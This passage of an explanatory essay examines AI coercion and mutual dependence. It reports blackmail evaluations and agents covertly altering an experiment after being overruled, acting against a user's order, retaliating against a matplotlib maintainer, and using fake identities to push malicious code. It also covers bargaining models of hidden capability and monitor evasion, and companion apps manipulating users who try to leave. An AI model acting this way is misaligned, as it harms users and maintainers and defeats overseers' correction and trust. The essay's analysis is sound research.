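Those rates no longer describe current models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests, and The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has also scored 0%.

However, a model can score zero because it has learned to behave well only in situations like the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

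Experiments on Sonnet 4 suggest why. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations lowered its average rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. Conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. Those conversations did not resemble the test, so the model must have learned something more general than how to answer it correctly. Anthropic has used such methods on all its models since Opus 4.5, so their rates of zero are more reassuring than Sonnet 4.5's.

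*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, describes a rerun of the blackmail scenario on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including Haiku 4.5. None of them blackmailed anyone in 24 runs. The researchers suspect that companies' training now covers the published scenarios. At least half the runs also hit a length limit before the model stated its decision, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail. With only 24 runs, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no blackmail even if the models blackmailed one time in ten.

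Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain broader but vaguer assessments. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, rates the overall risk as "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 models from six companies. They found blackmail, this time on behalf of a human. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. In another, it searched files belonging to a user's former wife and compiled a dossier for their settlement. In the boardroom case, the user was the coercer, using leverage the model had found for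 him.

Most of the other failures involved no threat. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, and the project leader overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, the model then secretly changed the experiment or its records, and in eight others it intervened without permission but told the team. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered that its user was misleading investors, and warned them from his laptop after he had told it to stop. The warning could seriously harm him, but the model wasn't using it to make him do anything, so it wasn't coercion.

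A system needs to coerce someone only when it can't achieve its goal without that person's cooperation. A low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence that a model won't resist when people overrule it.

### The dispute over the tests

A year before those results, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly cued the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), thought AI researchers were doing something similar with elaborate fictional scenarios.

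Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. The study therefore shows that models *can* produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work. Summerfield and colleagues wanted to know whether the same behaviour would occur in a less contrived setting. They also object to calling the models "willing" to do harm. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show that he is willing to hurt people in real life.

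The two sides disagree less about frequency than they seem to. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers, which is a good reason not to treat the rates as forecasts. Lynch led both the 2025 study and the newer simulations, which he and his colleagues defend as early warnings that give developers something concrete to measure. They acknowledge that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, often adjusting the details to particular models, and they caution against ranking models by the results.

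Kutasov and colleagues partly agree that the model was acting, since they too think it took the prompt for a story. But an agent with a real email account can send a real threat while playing a part. The Next Web similarly argues that the harm is the same either way. The risk depends on whether ordinary work ever gives a model the same cues. Real inboxes contain evidence of affairs, and companies replace software all the time, but an inbox that combines the two and leaves the model no honest alternative must be rare.

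Models may also have recognised that they were being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. A model might blackmail Kyle because it can tell that he is fictional, or refrain because it can tell that it is being watched. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs without such remarks, but they concede that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Newer models' good scores may also reflect such suspicion. According to Zvi, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 remarked on being tested more often than its recent predecessors did.

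### An attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, according to Willison, an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post as accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The Decoder reports that the agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, had researched his background first. Shambaugh's account, preserved in AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026), describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

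Nobody has independently confirmed that the agent acted alone. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared, and said they usually sent the agent only brief replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an order not to stand down, but no order to attack anyone.

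In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post by itself, a 20% chance that the person running it ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. The timing suggests autonomy, because the code, the attack and a later apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the only activity logs are those on GitHub, which hosts the code, and an anonymous statement can't be checked. The person running the agent could have sent it instructions at any time. Shambaugh has studied the evidence closely, but he is the victim, so his odds are best read as an informed guess.

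Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. It fits the definition imperfectly and looks more like retaliation, because Shambaugh had already refused and no threat preceded the post. It could still have pressured him, since he might have hoped that accepting the code would end the attacks, and other maintainers might hesitate to turn down the next agent. The post put his reputation at risk, for instance with an employer who looked him up. He could and did refuse, and he published his own account.

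It is easier to determine who was responsible than how autonomously the agent acted. The operator, a private individual, gave the agent combative instructions and left it running for six days after the attack. This person also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### Fake identities

The second incident happened in July 2026 at AISI, the institute where Summerfield and colleagues had written their critique. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge over 122 runs. The challenge was simulated, but the agents had access to the real internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions online, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

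In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to approve the code, using several fake identities it had created. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

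AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent did so because it kept looking for ways to finish a difficult task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, much as the blackmail scenario closed off other options. But agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

This is some evidence against the claim that such behaviour appears only in stories written to produce it, since AISI was measuring hacking skill and the maintainer was a real person. The conditions were still unusual, because AISI had switched off filters that normally block misuse. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

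Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. In August, AISI said it intended to have the case reviewed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

AISI reports pressure and deception, but no threat. The maintainer apparently had little to lose by refusing except the goodwill of fake people. The fake identities hid who was asking and why, so this was attempted manipulation rather than coercion. If it had worked, the maintainer would have approved the code without feeling forced, and people who used the software might have been harmed.

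### Where each side's hold came from

In the blackmail test, the model threatened Kyle because he had the authority to remove it. Its only means of pressuring him were an email account and a secret whose exposure would hurt him. The model could send an email in a moment, so Kyle could not count on wiping the model first.

Neither maintainer had a known secret for an agent to exploit, but the agents had other advantages. MJ Rathbun could produce long attacks much faster than Shambaugh could answer them, and it had no job or reputation to lose if it went too far. The agent in AISI's test could pose as several people at once. A maintainer may reasonably give more weight to a request that several people support, but this is unsafe when one program could be behind all of them.

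The maintainers' power over the agents was simpler. Each agent needed approval that only a maintainer could give, and the maintainers needed nothing from the agents, so in Emerson's terms the agents were the dependent party. Shambaugh could do without a slightly faster chart library, but he would have found it harder to reject the agent's code if the same agent had been fixing most of matplotlib's bugs for two years.

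## Does mutual need protect people as AI systems grow more capable?

Many people hope that humanity as a whole will keep the advantage that the two maintainers had over the agents, which needed their approval. AI systems use chips, electricity and data that people supply, so they would have to treat people well to keep getting them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines this hope with a bargaining model and concludes that mutual need protects people only while it lasts. Mohseni also gives reasons for assuming that growing capability will end that need.

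### Who expects the need to last

Some optimists think people will always have something to sell. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the supply of AI will always be limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people's interest in each other gives them a lasting advantage. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wants AI that complements human work, because people whose work is indispensable "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making".

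Other optimists expect AI to stay under control however capable it becomes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks it will remain subservient because people will set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson argues that if people and AI systems accept the same laws, people can retire and live on income from what they own.

None of these arguments requires AI to care about people. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks care is essential, and that an AI without something like a mother's concern for her baby will replace us. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion, but the model also gives a way to work out how much care would be enough.

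Relationships that benefit two species, which biologists call mutualisms, often break down when one partner stops needing the other. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do what it had needed them for. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them. Domesticated species survive alongside a much more powerful partner, but people control how they breed. Mohseni points out that in a lasting relationship of this kind with AI, people would be the domesticated species.

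### Better than a breakdown, worse than before

Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the deal broke down. That can be much worse than never having dealt with the other party. Suppose the translator earned £40,000 a year before she had an assistant and £50,000 in her first year with it. Her clients then get used to faster work and lower rates, so she would earn only £25,000 if she lost the assistant now. The operator can raise its fee until she keeps £30,000, and she will still pay because that is more than she would earn without the assistant. Nobody has threatened her, and both sides prefer the deal to a breakdown, but she is £10,000 a year worse off than before she signed up.

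Earlier work on bargaining between people and AI mostly compared peace with war, but Mohseni compares peace with a world in which AI had never existed. By that comparison, a peaceful agreement that both sides accept can leave humanity worse off. People's disagreement point, which is what they would have left if cooperation ended, can worsen without any fighting. For example, an AI can outbid them for land, energy and materials.

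### The bargaining model

The two parties in the model are all people and all AI systems. The model represents AI systems as pursuing goals because they behave as if they do, which implies nothing about their inner states. Anyone who expects AI to remain a tool can take the second party to be the people who control it, as the operator controls the translator's assistant.

The parties divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is:

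u_H = 1 − e^(−s × x)

Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632, which is their no-interaction baseline. AI raises s, so people can match that payoff with fewer resources.

The AI's output towards its own goal is:

G = κ × (1 − x), if people get at least a minimum share

G = θ × κ × (1 − x), if they get less

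The minimum share is the amount needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, the AI has to operate without their help, and its productivity drops to a fraction θ of what it was.

The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and people's payoff:

u_A = (1 − α) × G + α × u_H

The weight α is the AI's alignment, the degree to which its goals give weight to what is good for people.

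The agreement is the division that maximises this product, a standard solution in bargaining theory:

(people's gain over their disagreement point)^(1 − p) × (the AI's gain over its own)^p

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| κ (kappa) | Capability: the AI's output per unit of resources |
| θ (theta) | Independence: 0 if the AI can do nothing without people, 1 if it doesn't need them |
| δ (delta) | The fraction of their old payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
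| γ (gamma) | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its potential output |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself |
| α (alpha) | Alignment: 0 if the AI gives no weight to people's payoff, 1 if it cares about nothing else |

We can see how the parts fit together by putting illustrative round numbers, not estimates, into Mohseni's formulas. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, so that people need a share of 0.2 to match their old payoff of 0.632. Suppose also that the minimum share is 0.1 and that a breakdown would leave people with half their old payoff, or 0.316.

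### What trade can do without care

Suppose an AI gives no weight to people's welfare and people can't penalize it. It will give them resources only to keep them productive. It produces κ × (1 − x) with their help and κ × θ alone, so it gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. People need x to be more than 0.2, so a deal can benefit both only while θ is below 0.8.

Capability (κ) doesn't affect this limit, because it multiplies both what the AI produces with people and what it produces alone. A weak AI that could do without people might be a worse partner than a very capable one that couldn't maintain its own power stations. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.

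People also have leverage if they can destroy some of the AI's potential output when cooperation breaks down. If γ is the share they can destroy, the most the AI would concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. In our example, people facing a fully independent AI would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. That gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy three units of output, γ is 0.3 when capability is 10 but only 0.03 when capability is 100. A fully independent AI that made concessions for this reason would be better off without people, so the relationship would be a standoff rather than a mutualism.

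People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. The table shows their payoff in the example at different levels of independence, with γ and α at zero. A payoff below 0.632 leaves people worse off than before AI.

| AI's independence (θ) | People's payoff if bargaining power is equal | People's payoff if the AI has nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
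| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The top right figure is the most surprising because the AI depends completely on people, yet leaves them far below their old payoff. To keep them working, it has to give them the minimum share of 0.1, which is worth 0.393 to them, and it has the bargaining power to refuse more. They accept because a breakdown would leave them with 0.316. Under Emerson's equations, people would have a great deal of power over an AI that depended on them this much. In Mohseni's model, their use of that power is limited by how well they would do if they walked away.

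Mohseni also ran the model with more than 16,000 combinations of values. A deal that would benefit both sides without any alignment existed in 62.3% of them, but the parties reached one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they don't measure how likely either outcome is.

Competition between AI systems would help people, but only to a limited extent. Rival systems would bid for human cooperation until people received its full value, a share of 1 − θ. In the example, that share would be worth 0.92 to people when θ is 0.5, but only 0.39 when θ is 0.9. Copies of one model, or several models from one company, might also bargain together instead of competing.

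### How much an AI would have to care

When θ reaches 1, people have nothing to sell that the AI needs. If they can't impose costs on it either, only alignment can keep them at their old payoff. Giving them the share they need, which Mohseni calls x_h, costs the AI κ × x_h in output. It will do so only if it gives enough weight to people's old payoff of 0.632 to make up for that loss:

α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κ × x_h

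α > κ × x_h / (κ × x_h + 0.632)

In the example, x_h is 0.2. At a capability of 10, alignment must exceed 2 / 2.632, or 0.76. At a capability of 100, it must exceed 20 / 20.632, or 0.97. These lower bounds apply however the parties bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to about 0.84 and 0.98.

An engineer couldn't measure an alignment of 0.97, because the figure depends on the units of the two payoffs. Whatever the units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided the AI's goals are insatiable. By "insatiable", Mohseni means that the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to people, grows without limit.

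A good deal depends on the assumption that the value of an AI's goals grows with its capability. This is partly supported, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But an AI whose only goal is to finish a translation has little use for extra resources. Mohseni reran the model with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability. Where independence, bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the median alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51, and no combination of parameter values required more than 0.9. Most of those cases would still require some alignment, but it would not have to be nearly perfect.

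An AI also has to be aligned with people's actual welfare. Suppose it is instead aligned with a measurable proxy, such as users' ratings, and only half of that measure tracks how well people are doing. By Mohseni's formula, a nominal alignment of 0.98 then counts as 0.96, below the bound of 0.97 at a capability of 100. Training on thumbs-up ratings would have this problem even if the resulting system pursued almost nothing except its ratings.

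### Promises and hidden capability

People could try to stop AI development while AI still needs them. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI and keep their current deal, or let it go ahead and bargain again when the AI is stronger. In the model, people halt development if they expect the later deal to be worse for them.

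Halting AI development may leave both people and the AI poorer than they could have been, since more capable AI might produce enough for everyone to gain. The AI could try to prevent a halt by promising people a fixed share of what it later produces, but people know it could break that promise once it is stronger. International relations scholars use the same reasoning to explain why a declining state may start a war against a rising one. The promise would need to be enforced, and by then the AI might be able to outthink the enforcers. Mohseni therefore recommends building enforcement mechanisms while people can still halt development, since the AI would have more say over the terms of any built later.

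Moderate alignment can make people more likely to halt AI development when halting leaves both sides worse off. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, people did this in 65% of the possible later situations when the AI had no alignment, and in 86% when its alignment was 0.8. A fairly well-aligned AI gives people such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing development. These halts disappeared only once alignment passed about 0.995.

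People would also need to know when to halt, and a capable AI may have a reason to hide this from them. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable and let the rest continue. A capable AI then does better by appearing weak, as long as it loses less by hiding than the chance of escaping detection multiplied by the value of continuing. If continuing is worth 10 and tests catch 60% of those that hide, it will hide if it loses less than 4 by doing so. In Mohseni's model, when highly capable systems are rare enough, all of them hide, including the well-aligned ones, so concealed capability would not then be evidence of bad intentions.

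Mohseni's aligned AI gives weight to people's payoff but not to honesty. If developers trained a system that wouldn't deceive its evaluators even for a good cause, the result would not apply to it. Concealment is technically possible, since researchers have got language models to underperform deliberately in capability tests, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Mohseni advises against basing a halt on measured capability alone, because such a rule rewards concealment.

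### Which AI systems spread

Treating AI as one party leaves out how companies constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems. If systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, well-aligned systems are at a disadvantage because they give some of their resources to people.

Suppose an aligned variant leaves people a 30% share and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch 60% of the misaligned variants and take away 80% of what they hold, so misaligned variants lose 48% on average (0.6 × 0.8). Because this is more than the 30% that aligned variants give up, the misaligned variants die out.

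It becomes more complicated if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. The more of them are misaligned, the fewer are left to do the monitoring, so detection falls. Mohseni derives a tipping point, which in this case is:

1 − 0.3 / 0.48 = 0.375

If 20% of the systems are misaligned, the expected loss is still 0.384, and the misaligned systems die out. If half are misaligned, the expected loss falls to 0.24, and they take over. Monitors from outside the population would remove this tipping point, but they would still have to catch misaligned systems often enough as those systems got better at hiding.

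Mohseni counts any loss imposed on a misaligned variant as a sanction, such as when a company retires it or customers stop using it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update was a sanction in this sense. Customers are less reliable monitors, since the users in OpenAI's test seemed to like that model.

The result depends on AI systems spreading in proportion to the resources they keep, which they do not do at present. Companies decide which systems to run, and they mostly choose ones that people will use and pay for. Mohseni acknowledges that selection by developers is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Misaligned systems would gain the advantage they have in the model only if they could hold their own resources and use them to expand.

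One well-aligned system would not be enough to protect people. Mohseni also considers several AI systems that all care about people to some degree. Each would prefer that another provide for people, so the most caring system gives the most and grows more slowly than the rest. If any system with resources is less aligned than a single AI would need to be, people's share eventually falls to a level that gives them no more than their old payoff.

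### Which people keep their leverage

People also bargain as many separate parties. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, they undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. This holds no matter how badly the AI needs what they are selling. The translator is in this position with the operator, as one subscriber among many.

Some people would be in a much better position, especially those who control the supply of chips or data centres. Mohseni considers a case where an elite of 5% controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays above its old payoff without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. To do the same, everyone else needs the AI's alignment to be 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. But this gap comes from assuming that everyone else also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gives them the same bargaining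 power and conflict losses as the elite, they need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

Controlling the supply of chips is a common proposal for keeping AI safe. A government or company that could cut off an AI's chips would have leverage over the AI, but whether the rest of the population benefited would depend on how that government or company treated them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without any confrontation with AI. As Mohseni summarises their argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation would remove that reliance. Similarly, political scientists have observed that states that get little of their revenue from taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. AI systems wouldn't have to threaten or deceive anyone for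 people to lose influence this way, so tests for blackmail would miss it. Detecting it would require measuring how much decision-making power people still have.

### Would people's work still be worth paying for?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use the economic concept of comparative advantage to explain why people might still find work after AI has surpassed them at everything. Suppose a tax lawyer bills her clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

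An AI could be in the lawyer's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people could, but any computing power it used to control repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. So it might hire people to look after the machines and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

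Mutual need protects people only if they don't use up what the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI that lacks chips may gain from hiring them. But people need energy to live, and if energy is the limit, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Smith makes a similar exception in his argument.

Mohseni replies that the prospect of work isn't enough. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what the AI produces, so θ is below 1. But to keep their old payoff in our example, people would have to add more than a fifth of the AI's output. If they added only 15%, the AI could still gain by hiring them, but they would all be worse off despite having jobs, because the most it would pay is worth about 0.53 to them, compared with 0.632 before.

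### Cheap to keep, or easy to leave alone

Perhaps AI will make the economy so large that people's needs become trivial. This argument has some merit. If people's productivity and the AI's capability both grew tenfold in our example, people would need only 2% of the resources, and the lower bound on alignment would stay at 0.76 when it would otherwise rise to 0.97.

But an AI that cares nothing for people and no longer needs them has no reason to leave them even 2%. If people need fewer resources, the AI doesn't have to care about them as much to leave them enough, but it still has to care. There may also be a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need.

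A related hope is that an independent AI will leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that if the AI took nothing people had, they would keep their old payoff even after bargaining broke down, though the two sides would no longer be partners. This outcome requires an AI that doesn't want what people have, so it again depends on whether the AI's goals are insatiable.

The writer Matthew Barnett argues that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees when the AI has limited goals and people care only about consumption, since satisfying such people takes few resources. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and the AI has a reason to resist correction that would interfere with its goal. The more effective the correction, the more aligned the AI must be to accept it. Even an AI with modest goals therefore needs some alignment.

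### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose using the law to make cooperation worthwhile. They start from the present, when companies own AI systems and can delete or retrain them as they please. A company has good reason to replace a system whose goals differ from its own, and a sufficiently capable system has good reason to prevent that.

They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would get more if neither did.

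Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve the problem either. Such a right takes value from people and gives it to the AI, and there may not be enough for both sides to prefer peace. In the game above, people have up to 5,000 to share. To avoid conflict, they must keep more than 3,000 and give the AI more than 1,000, which is possible. But if the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999, no such division would exist. The AI would also have little reason to believe that people would continue to respect the right.

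Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage would let people and AI systems trade, which leaves both sides with more than they had. Salib and Goldstein argue that if the two can make many small, enforceable deals with no fixed end, both will eventually gain more from trading than from a single attack. Companies already have these rights, although nobody thinks they are conscious. Studies of human conflict support the general idea. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today.

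Those groups needed each other's goods, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument also requires AI systems to keep wanting something from people. They set aside AI powerful enough to overcome humanity without risk. Their disagreement with Mohseni is therefore largely about timing. Salib and Goldstein think people's work may remain valuable for much longer than most commentators expect, whereas Mohseni asks what happens when it isn't valuable enough.

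Salib and Goldstein also judge success by a different standard than Mohseni does. They want to prevent a catastrophic conflict, and by that standard a peace that left people poorer than before AI would still be a great improvement. Mohseni would say that such a peace had failed to deliver mutualism. Property rights might hasten that outcome, because an AI could use its earnings to buy the robots and power stations that would make it independent. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use contracts to gain power, but think the incentive to keep trading makes it less serious than it seems.

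Other laws could protect people by penalizing an AI for violations. In Mohseni's model these penalties are another form of γ, so they would have to keep pace with what the AI could produce. Someone would also have to enforce the laws after people had lost their own leverage. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

### Mutual benefit under governance

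Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful about managing the relationship. Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems keep developing together and each supplies what the other needs. Institutions would limit how far AI may develop on its own, keep its actions reversible where possible, and let people challenge its decisions.

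Chakraborty simulated this with four quantities that influence one another over time: people's well-being, the AI's level of development, the strength of governance, and conflict. Of 1,225 starting combinations of AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7.0% to a state where both sides were stuck with little benefit. The AI's starting level of development mattered most. When it was low or moderate, nearly any initial level of governance led to coexistence, while a high starting level usually led to domination.

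Another set of simulations compared different amounts of governance. The coexistence index is high when people, AI and governance are all doing well and conflict is under control. The domination index measures how far the AI has pulled ahead of people and governance.

| | Coexistence index | Domination index | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
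| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

As Chakraborty acknowledges, the equations were not estimated from real data, so these results are not forecasts. The 52.5% describes a grid of starting points, not the odds for our own world. Heavy governance also scores low partly because the index rewards AI development, so a society that deliberately kept AI weak would lose points for achieving its goal.

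The theorems that accompany the simulations have a more basic limitation. They assume that the whole system moves to increase one overall score, which adds safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and subtracts conflict. This in effect gives people and AI systems a shared objective, so the theorems don't cover the case that Mohseni models, in which their objectives differ.

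One of Chakraborty's theorems guarantees that the system will settle into the same state wherever it starts, but only when the forces that restrain it, including governance, outweigh the ways in which people and AI reinforce each other's growth. The simulations had several possible end states, so if they followed the same equations, this condition can't have held and the guarantee doesn't cover the cases where domination occurred. A stable state can also be a bad one, as the heavily governed society illustrates.

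Chakraborty expects AI to keep needing people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. In the formal model, what each side needs from the other stays fixed while the AI develops, so the AI can never outgrow its need for people. Mohseni's θ allows for the AI outgrowing that need, but nobody has measured θ. Researchers could start by recording each year which jobs in chipmaking, power generation and data centre repair still require a person.

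## Can people leave, and what stops them?

In Mohseni's bargaining model, how well people do depends largely on what they would have left if they walked away. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a company, party or state gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A company loses money when customers leave, and it can learn why from their complaints. Complaints carry more weight when they come from people who could take their money elsewhere.

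The threat to leave has to be credible. If the operator can guess that the translator will pay a higher fee anyway, it has little reason to listen when she complains. Anything that makes leaving harder therefore weakens her complaints too. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites Engels's argument that people who can't take their data with them have less power to negotiate when a platform changes its prices or service.

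Hirschman's third term is loyalty. Loyal customers put up with more, but they also stay long enough to complain, some of them very persistently. An operator whose product makes people attached to it gets both effects.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The smallest kind of exit is ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations the share could exceed half. Because a farewell signals that the user is about to leave, the app can reply before they go.

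The researchers then tested six popular companion apps with GPT-4o playing the user, although they call the 1,200 farewells "real" in the paper's abstract. GPT-4o chatted for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. The paper's headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) leaves out Flourish. Including it would lower the rate to 31%. Neither figure is the chance that a typical user gets such a reply, because each app counts equally however many people use it.

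Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. It shows that a companion app can let people leave, but one app is not enough to tell whether its business model, its purpose or something else made the difference.

The table lists the six tactics, with the wording that the researchers later tested on people.

| Tactic | Wording tested | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
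|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral reply) | A plain farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
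| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

The audit can't show why the apps reply this way. Operators might have instructed the apps to keep people talking, or training might have favoured replies that did. On several apps, the researchers chatted with popular role-play characters, and a reply in which the character grabs the user's arm may just continue the role-play.

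### Do the tactics keep people talking?

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,458 US adults in total (the abstract says 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. A button to end the conversation then appeared, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

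All five tactics kept people longer. Fear of missing out was the most effective, raising the average number of further messages from a neutral figure of 0.23 to 3.6. The paper's "up to 14×" is the size of that increase, about 14 times the neutral figure. Time spent rose less steeply, from 16 seconds to 98.

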